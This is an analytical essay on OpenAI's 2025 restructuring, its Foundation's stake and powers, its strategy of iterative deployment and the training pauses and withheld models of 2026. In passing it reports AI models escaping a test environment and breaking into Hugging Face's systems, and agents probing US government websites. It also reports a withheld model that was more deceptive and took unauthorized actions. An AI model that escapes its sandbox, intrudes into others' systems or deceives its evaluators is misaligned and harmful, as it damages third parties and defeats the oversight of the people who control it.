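The Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth roughly $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to additional shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI called the extra shares "significant" but did not disclose the number. Microsoft held 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

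The Foundation's 26% stake is its claim on the company's value. Its power over the board comes separately from its Class N shares, which let it appoint every director. It could own 5% of the company and still appoint them all, as long as it kept those shares.

Other shareholders have one power over the board, which is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft's stake is so large that the others could not succeed without it. Even if they removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain pointed out that a director might still hesitate to anger the other shareholders.

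Choosing a company's directors also gives less control than running it. The old nonprofit had authority to manage the partnership, but the Foundation must work through directors, who balance the mission against shareholders' interests except on safety and security.

The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI, according to Not For Private Gain. Under a narrower limit reported by Fortune (2025), Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030 or when AGI is verified, whichever comes first. The Foundation's safety committee could stop the release of a dangerous AGI. But if the AGI were safe, the Foundation would have no special right to decide whether to sell it, give it away or hand it to a government.

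### When the old share would have been worth more

In a simple model of what the nonprofit exchanged, let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually distributes and C the most that investors and employees could receive under their caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit received what was left, V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. Under the new one, it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, so V = C/0.74, or about 1.35 times C.

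OpenAI has not published the caps, so the table uses an assumed C of $370 billion. This puts the break-even point at $500 billion, the company value implied by a 26% stake worth $130 billion.

| Total distributed (V) | Nonprofit's share, old structure | Foundation's share, new structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $630 billion | $260 billion |
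| $5 trillion | $4.63 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The result depends heavily on C. If capped claims came to $2 trillion, the old structure would be better for the nonprofit only above about $2.7 trillion.

Whatever the true figure, the new structure pays more if OpenAI does moderately well, and the old one paid more if it did spectacularly well. Comparing them using only an average forecast is therefore misleading. If C is still $370 billion, and V has a 95% chance of being $200 billion and a 5% chance of being $6 trillion, the old claim would be worth about $280 billion on average and the new one about $127 billion. Nearly all the old claim's value lay in the unlikely outcome. The average V is $490 billion, just below the break-even point, so using that average alone would slightly favor the new structure. OpenAI had designed the cap for the unlikely outcome. Altman said in 2020 that if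 OpenAI captured a vast share of all future value, that share was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

The model leaves out the warrant, which would increase the Foundation's share at the highest valuations in the table. But at $5 trillion, the Foundation would need about 93% of the company to match what it would have received under the old structure, given the assumed value of C. The model also leaves out taxes, the timing of payments, new share issues, any rise in the caps, and a stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held before the change.

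The biggest simplification is using the same V for both structures. OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough capital with the caps in place. If so, keeping them would have made V smaller. If removing them raised V from $400 billion to $1 trillion, the nonprofit's share would rise from $30 billion to $260 billion. No one can observe how OpenAI would have done with the caps intact, so it is impossible to tell from these numbers whether the exchange was good.

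### The coalition's objections and the case for the deal

Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the December 2024 plan and the final deal on eight points. In condensed form:

| Component | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Yes, over management | No | Over safety and security, and through the choice of directors |
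| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed terms |
| Mostly independent board | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist a rival | Yes | No by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
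| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education and science | Health, and resilience to AI's risks |

The coalition concluded that the deal was "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It objected that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. The public cannot tell what "safety and security" covers, because OpenAI has not published the 2024 board resolution that defines the safety committee's powers.

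The coalition's objection to the warrant is relevant to the 2023 essay. Because the warrant pays only if the value of OpenAI's shares grows tenfold by a deadline, it gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed, and the Foundation's committee is the body that can halt a release. The ordinary shares create a milder conflict, since a delay that lowers OpenAI's value also shrinks the Foundation's endowment. OpenAI's cap was meant to weaken the financial motive for taking risks, but the new structure leaves that motive in place and relies on a legal duty to ignore it.

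Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejected the whole exchange. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman and then took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors. The group's co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. If Weissman is right, the deal gave up less real control than the coalition's table suggests, but the control the states preserved may also be worth little.

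The strongest argument for the change is that OpenAI needed more capital. It had concluded as early as 2019 that donations could not pay for the computing it needed, and by October 2025 it had agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. A nonprofit that controlled a laboratory too poor to train leading models would have little influence over how AGI turned out. This argument supports offering investors better terms, but it does not show that OpenAI had to remove every limit on their returns. It could perhaps have raised the caps, or kept a cap that applied only to extraordinary profits. Outsiders cannot judge whether either option would have attracted enough investment without knowing what terms investors demanded.

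The Foundation's endowment is easier to verify. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million. At the end of that year, it held about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation can sell shares and spend the proceeds now, whereas the old claim would have paid nothing until investors reached their caps. It has pledged $25 billion for health and for technical work on resilience to AI.

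The nonprofit has spent little compared with these assets. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that $1 billion was less than 1% of the nonprofit's holdings, then close to $200 billion, while American private foundations must spend about 5% a year. The nonprofit is not legally a private foundation, so that minimum does not apply to it. A new organization also needs time to hire people who can give money away well.

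The coalition itself made some of the arguments for enforceable terms. The attorneys general always had the power to supervise the nonprofit, but they now have a specific list of obligations to check and regular meetings to ask about them. The states may therefore watch OpenAI more closely than before, even though the nonprofit they supervise has less authority over the business.

### The first year under the new terms

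The best public evidence of how the safety committee works is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that no one at the company had pushed back. This counts against Weissman's claim that the nonprofit never imposes anything on the business, but Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

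Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a different account at the same trial, calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been denying the committee's role. Still, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time directors.

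In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public does not know whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. The incident is better evidence of bad judgment than of a breach, because directors could ignore shareholders' interests, as the rule requires, and still underestimate a danger. Establishing a breach would require records of what the directors considered.

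Such records are especially important because the two boards overlap, and directors who sit on both cannot easily oversee themselves. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a first-anniversary review by critics of the deal. OpenAI met the requirement for a second Foundation director who is not on the company's board by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine must put the mission first as Foundation directors and balance it against shareholders' interests as company directors. They have to attend training on the difference every year.

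OpenAI's leaders can profit from its growth through stakes in companies that do business with it, as well as through shares in OpenAI itself. The same review cites court filings that value Altman's stakes in such companies at over $2 billion. It gives the example of a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and a director, Adam D'Angelo, all own equity. The critics call this self-dealing. The stakes create conflicts of interest that neither the old profit cap nor the Foundation's 26% share of OpenAI would address, though the stakes alone do not show that OpenAI paid too much or that any of the three influenced the contract.

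### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Kolter and Taylor were testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left the nonprofit's board in 2018. Musk argued that the company had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. After the two states accepted the recapitalization, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" and promised to keep fighting.

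A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict removed a serious threat to OpenAI's new structure, but it decided only Musk's claims. The attorneys general had not brought the case, and the verdict does not take away their power to enforce the nonprofit's duties or the terms they negotiated.

The jury did not have to decide whether the Foundation received a fair price for the profits it gave up, whether its directors use their powers well, or how broadly to read "safety and security". An attorney general will probably have to bring any case that raises those questions. California has already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

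### OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public

The recapitalization gave OpenAI ordinary shares that it could list on a stock exchange. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that the company was leaning toward postponing a listing from that year to 2027. Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

In a September interview with Fortune, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Safety may have been a real reason for waiting, but OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Ma reported that a major consideration then was the stock-market debut of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares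 had jumped and then quickly fallen. Market conditions and safety concerns both favored waiting, so the delay is little evidence of which OpenAI would put first if they conflicted.

In the same interview, Altman defended the "incredibly complicated structure" that OpenAI had put up with for years. He said the company needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". A stock market listing would make such decisions harder, because a cautious decision could visibly lower the share price.

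A public listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control. If OpenAI issued 10% more shares, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to about 23.6%, but it would still appoint every director through its Class N shares. The smaller stake would make it slightly easier for other shareholders to remove directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. To weaken the Class N shares before listing, OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent, and the Foundation would have to notify California before giving it.

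The Foundation's stake could also shrink under OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their equity. OpenAI has not said whether its contribution would be new shares, which would dilute every owner, or shares that the Foundation already holds. In the second case, the whole contribution would come from the charity's stake alone.

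## OpenAI's case for a gradual transition and what became of it

OpenAI set out its case for a gradual transition in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the essay Altman wrote in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. The essay presents the profit cap and the nonprofit's control as safeguards, but much of it is about how fast AI should improve and how the public should receive it.

### Small steps and a slow climb

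OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful systems as it built them and learn from running them in the real world, a practice it now calls iterative deployment. People would see what the technology could do while the stakes were fairly low. Companies and workers could adjust, lawmakers could write rules, and OpenAI could correct its mistakes. The company wanted to avoid any situation that gave the world only "one shot to get it right".

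In the essay, OpenAI also wrote that it thought a slower takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be easier to make safe. It added that slowing down might matter even if nobody needed the time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, because society would still have to adapt.

These claims are different, because releasing models in small steps does not slow the growth of AI ability. Suppose that ability, on some scale, doubles every four months. A company that releases one model a year gives the public an eightfold jump each time. A company that releases a model every four months gives the public one doubling at a time, which is easier to absorb. After three years, customers of both companies have AI that is 512 times as capable as when they started. To slow that growth, developers would have to do less research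 or less training.

A slow takeoff could also end in a sudden transition, for example if a laboratory took ten years to go from human-level AI to something far beyond it, kept all of the work secret, and released the result in one day.

### The argument for starting early

In a footnote, OpenAI sorted possible futures by whether AGI came soon or late and whether the takeoff after it was fast or slow. Many people at the company thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. They expected an early AGI to make the takeoff slower, partly because the compute overhang would be smaller.

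A compute overhang is a stock of chips that could run much more capable AI than anyone yet knows how to build. If researchers stopped for ten years while chipmakers carried on, a lab that then found a better method could immediately run it on ten years' worth of new hardware, and AI might improve very suddenly. If researchers use the hardware as it arrives, they soon need more chips and data centers to go further, and those take years to build and are hard to hide. OpenAI also thought developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon, presumably because only a few were close to it.

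Starting early leaves less time before the takeoff but more time during it. If it shortens preparation by four years and lengthens the takeoff by one, it is worthwhile only if that one year is more useful than the four. It could be, because researchers could test safety methods on the systems that actually worried them and use those systems as assistants.

But OpenAI argued as if its releases had no effect on the supply of chips or the number of competitors. A successful product attracts investors, who pay for more chips, and rivals, who train their own models. ChatGPT appears to have attracted both. With more spending on chips, AI progress may not hit a hardware limit when OpenAI expected it to, and with more competitors, it is harder to agree to slow down. OpenAI has itself become one of the largest buyers of computing power.

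The argument also depends on hardware being the main limit on AI progress. OpenAI admitted in the essay that an AGI able to speed up its own development could change the world "surprisingly quickly", even after a slow start. If AI systems found much better ways to use existing chips, a shortage of new ones would do less to keep the transition gradual.

### Scott Alexander's criticism, and a defense

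The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI's essay to an imagined ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He liked the commitments but complained that OpenAI neither apologized for what it had done so far nor planned to stop doing it.

Alexander accused OpenAI of "burning timeline", or using up the time that safety researchers needed. On this view, even a harmless chatbot could do damage by bringing dangerous systems closer. In the year before he wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031, which cut the time left to learn to control it from about twenty years to eight. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and OpenAI was not responsible for the whole change.

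He also noticed that the essay's case for gradual release did not justify going at full speed. A company that wanted society to adapt would release a model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it was preparing to announce GPT-4.

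Alexander then tried to supply the missing arguments himself. The first was the compute overhang. The second was that careful developers should save their lead over careless ones until dangerous systems exist, when time to study them would be most valuable. The third was that hurrying might cause an early, survivable scare, giving the world more time to respond before anything worse happened. He was skeptical of all three. Rivals had caught up with every lead so far, and the safety researchers he knew were already busy with existing models. The plan also required companies that were hurrying now to behave responsibly later, when more money would be at stake.

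Later events have supported the defense more than Alexander might have expected. In 2023 OpenAI promised to become more cautious as the danger grew, not to slow down immediately, and in 2026 it paused training and withheld a model. The scare also came, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the recent jump in capabilities had led the company to support some bills it had not endorsed before.

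Work on making models more capable has also produced safety methods. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gave the example of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which became possible only once models reasoned in writing. A laboratory that had waited for theory to solve alignment could not have discovered this method.

That is a good reason to build capable models before trying to solve every safety problem, but a weaker reason to build them as fast as possible, because researchers could have learned the same lessons from each model over a longer period. If OpenAI's early releases brought dangerous AI forward by years, the pauses it has described so far make up for little of that lost time.

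### How OpenAI reinterpreted GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI gave a new account of its own history in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the earlier view, OpenAI could only practice for the sudden jump, by treating the weak systems it already had with "outsized caution". It now thought it could make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

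OpenAI had already described progress as continuous in 2023, when it called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". It now also used this idea to explain its handling of GPT-2 in 2019, which it attributed to the older, mistaken view.

GPT-2 was a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. OpenAI initially withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It showed a demonstration to some news outlets, and released a partial version and then the whole model over the following months. Many academic researchers thought these fears were exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

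Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in those decisions, objected to the new account (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was already iterative deployment, and that none of its caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He was more worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people with concerns would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and that without it OpenAI would "just keep shipping".

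OpenAI apparently softened the passage soon after publishing it. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, quotes a version in which OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The current text uses "outsized" and the more accurate "initially didn't release".

In *Our principles*, a year later, Altman called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but added that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He largely conceded Brundage's point about the history, but this did not settle the dispute about caution. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that does not show that OpenAI was wrong to check. OpenAI did not know that beforehand, and the check delayed it by only a few months.

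Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, made a different objection to the 2025 statement. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them, and that some of OpenAI's future systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. In that case, experience with one model would be a poor guide to the next. OpenAI had allowed for some of this, writing that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed.

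### From iterative deployment to resilience

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) contrasts two views. In the first, AI will spread like earlier technologies, and society will have a chance to adapt with ordinary laws. In the second, superintelligence will arrive faster than anything humanity has seen. OpenAI concluded that most developers, and almost all uses of AI at about the current level, should face minimal additional regulation. It thought companies would probably need to work closely with several governments on self-improving AI.

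OpenAI was less definite about slowing down than it had been in 2023, when it wrote that coordination to slow down at critical junctures "will likely be important". It now hoped that safety research could inform decisions such as "whether the whole field should slow development" as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research behind more capable AI systems. OpenAI was firmer that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, but that statement did not cover building them.

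In April 2026, Altman described his principle of resilience as "an expansion of our long-held strategy of iterative deployment". Under the original strategy, OpenAI released a model, watched how people used it, and improved the next one. Resilience also requires people outside OpenAI to build defenses. Altman's examples were developing medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and using AI to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software before attackers exploit them. In their June plan, Altman and Pachocki compared such defenses to the seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests that societies developed for cars.

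This view of adaptation is more realistic than the 2023 essay's, since experience with a chatbot does little to protect anyone from an engineered virus. It also means society needs more time, because vaccines and laws take longer to produce than opinions about a new product. Altman accepted that society and technology develop together and that this "requires time". He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". But he didn't say what would start such a period or who could declare one.

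### The plan to automate AI research

The first of the three goals in the June 2026 plan is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki wrote of an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. This is a forecast about a share of the work, not a deadline for building a system that does research alone.

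In 2023, OpenAI called AI that accelerates science a special case, "perhaps more impactful than everything else", because an AGI that sped up its own progress could make the last stages of the transition very fast. In 2026, OpenAI's plan included AI that accelerates AI research as a company goal. In the same plan, Altman and Pachocki supported an international organization that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". OpenAI was therefore working on the technology most likely to cause a fast takeoff while calling for a way to slow development that others would have to help create.

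Pachocki explained the combination in September. Alignment is a hard research problem, and he thought researchers would need AI systems to help solve it. He also believed that OpenAI could stay at the frontier only by directing its work toward recursive self-improvement. But he said that greatly accelerating this research was not the right choice for the field as a whole. He wanted to steer it toward safety and also coordinate a slowdown. These views are consistent for a company that wants everyone to slow down but expects to lose its influence by slowing down alone. In practice, such a company continues its own research until others agree to slow down too.

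Three days after Pachocki's essay, Lehane wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that OpenAI should not pursue it until the company could do so safely. Both statements depend on a line between AI that speeds up research under human supervision and AI that runs the research by itself. Neither text gives a test for when a company has crossed that line, though Lehane asked governments to develop common ways of measuring progress toward it.

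### Five undertakings from the 2023 essay

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, and that it would operate as if the risks were existential. Its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, later turned some of this caution into rules. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and the board's safety committee oversees the decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

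OpenAI applied the Critical rule in August 2026, when it slowed work on Astra, a model in development, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It launched GPT-6 Astra the following month. OpenAI has kept the promise of growing caution and made it more specific, though its own leaders still judge how much caution is enough.

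The essay also called it important "that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". OpenAI gave no unit for either kind of progress, so nobody can calculate the ratio. The share of computing power used for safety is one rough substitute. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it never received that much. OpenAI dissolved the team that year. In 2026, the company estimated that a new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, but that is a share of a much smaller total than in the earlier promise.

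Pachocki's essay contains better but discouraging evidence. He reported meaningful progress on alignment but warned that it "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence". He also wrote that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on monitoring its models' reasoning. That month Lehane set a different standard, under which OpenAI should meet certain safety requirements even if doing so slowed the growth of capabilities. That is easier to check than whether alignment is progressing sufficiently faster than intelligence, provided that someone specifies the requirements.

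OpenAI has done part of what it proposed on independent audits before release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered a list of questions, and the answers made METR more confident in its results. Such an evaluation informs the company's decision but cannot stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI went further and backed a federal law requiring independent assessments. It also endorsed two California bills, one to designate qualified assessors and another to set standards for AI auditors.

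OpenAI suggested that it might one day be important for the leading developers to agree on how quickly the computing power behind new models could grow. By April 2026, Altman was defending OpenAI's own very large purchases of computing power. The company held back its largest planned training run that summer, but this was a temporary hold on one run, not a limit on growth. In late November, it proposed that developers agree on limits to capability instead (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

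The last of these commitments was to slow down at critical junctures. OpenAI expected in 2023 to do this together with other developers, but in 2026 it slowed down several times on its own.

### The slowdowns of 2026

| Disclosed in 2026 | What OpenAI slowed or stopped | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 July | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Unwanted behavior that its tests had missed |
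| 7 August | Development of Astra | Possible Critical ability in hacking |
| 18 August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, with no end date | Need for stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Late September | Training of its latest models | Unexpected conduct by its agents on government websites |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

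OpenAI restored limited use of the long-task model after adding safeguards, and concluded in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence that a company can learn from using a model before selling it, but little evidence about whether the public adapts to a released model, since only OpenAI's staff had access.

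OpenAI's August measures went further. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described a pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources toward safety. When OpenAI halted training again in September, it said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

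OpenAI made all of these decisions after finding a problem or being unable to rule one out. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI had envisioned a more deliberate approach, in which developers would foresee a dangerous period and agree in advance to slow down. Another of the year's delays came at the request of the Trump administration, which in June asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

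### How fast the climb has been

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

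At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and a model released six months after another can handle tasks about three times as long. To keep each step to a doubling or less, a developer would have to release a new model every 3.6 months. If a legislature took two years to pass a law, time horizons would grow a hundredfold in that time. Even if OpenAI releases models frequently, institutions can still fall further behind with each release.

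The growth rate looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

It is less clear how much the trend reveals about ordinary work. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed. He also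 found that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

If Naam is right, workplaces may be getting a more gradual transition than METR's tests suggest. That would be partly luck, since it results from the messiness of real work and not from a decision to go slowly. In some fields, though, the tests are the better guide. An attacker looking for a flaw in a computer system can check whether an attack worked, so fast progress on checkable tasks matters there even if models remain poor at judgment.

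METR's trend shows that the field as a whole was not slowing down during the months when OpenAI paused. Because the trend covers models from many developers, it cannot show whether OpenAI kept its word.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. It was also more prone to deception than earlier models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

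Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model. Either way, customers did not wait long for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some of the clearest evidence that OpenAI's promise of caution affects its behavior. The company gave up a product that it expected to be a major improvement because of how the model behaved in tests, before any customer had come to harm. But it gave up less than it might have. As Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Sol and Luna, that same month. It also had reasons to look careful, since it had just disclosed the incidents on government websites and AI executives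 were due to meet President Trump the next day.

Withholding a finished model does not slow the takeoff much, because the company keeps what it learned from building it. It can even make the transition less gradual for the public, who skip a version and get two rounds of improvement at once. That is reasonable to accept in order to keep a deceptive model off the market, but it means the two halves of the 2023 essay can conflict. The training pause OpenAI announced a few days earlier was more relevant to the speed of the takeoff. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

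Jackson credited OpenAI for shelving the model but argued that a private company should not make such decisions. Lehane had made a similar case less than three weeks earlier, asking for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Until such standards exist, OpenAI's executives decide when a model is safe enough to sell, and the Foundation's part-time safety committee is the main check on them.

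## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it feared the last stage of AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The decision to stop would depend on a competitor's progress rather than OpenAI's own test results. OpenAI would work out the details in separate agreements, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

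### Why a developer would promise to help a competitor

Suppose Lab A is six months from AGI and Lab B is eight months away. Lab A could spend five more months on testing, which would cut the risk of a disaster from 20% to 5%. But then it would finish in eleven months, three months after Lab B, and Lab B may be less careful. So Lab A skips the tests. Lab B expects this and cuts its own testing too.

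If Lab A believes Lab B's promise to stop competing and help, Lab A can take all five months. It may need less time, because Lab B's researchers can share the work. Even years earlier, trusting the promise gives Lab A less reason to hurry.

The promise takes only one competitor out of the race. Suppose Lab A is six months from AGI, Lab B stops competing to help it, and Lab C is nine months away. Lab A can delay by only three months before Lab C catches up, so Lab B's help matters mainly if it gets five months of testing done in three. The promise also gives labs a reason to speed up or exaggerate their progress, because the first to get close to AGI wins the help of a major competitor. OpenAI at least avoided promising this help to a reckless lab by requiring the leader to have good values and care about safety.

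The clause fits awkwardly with another principle in the Charter, that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. The two are compatible, since a lab far behind the leaders has little help to offer and nobody fears its competition. But together they require OpenAI to compete hard until it has to stop, after its staff and investors have spent years trying to win.

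### What each condition requires

OpenAI did not explain whose values a "value-aligned" project must share, or how anyone would check. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) found the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic remarkably similar, so all three would qualify if judged by their stated aims. Lévesque also argued that all three companies end up resolving conflicts in favor of their financial interests, which, if true, would disqualify them all, including OpenAI. It would be more useful to ask whether a project with OpenAI's help would handle AGI better than the same project racing against OpenAI.

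"Safety-conscious" is equally open to interpretation. It could mean having safety researchers and a published policy, as all the leading developers do. It could also mean making real sacrifices to avoid danger, which is harder to show but would be much more informative to an assessor.

The phrase "comes close to building AGI before we do" has two possible meanings. It may mean that the rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI gets close, in which case the clause can never apply once OpenAI is itself close. Or it may mean that the rival is close to building AGI first, in which case the clause still applies when OpenAI is right behind. The second meaning fits the purpose of the clause better, because a race would be most dangerous when OpenAI is right behind the rival.

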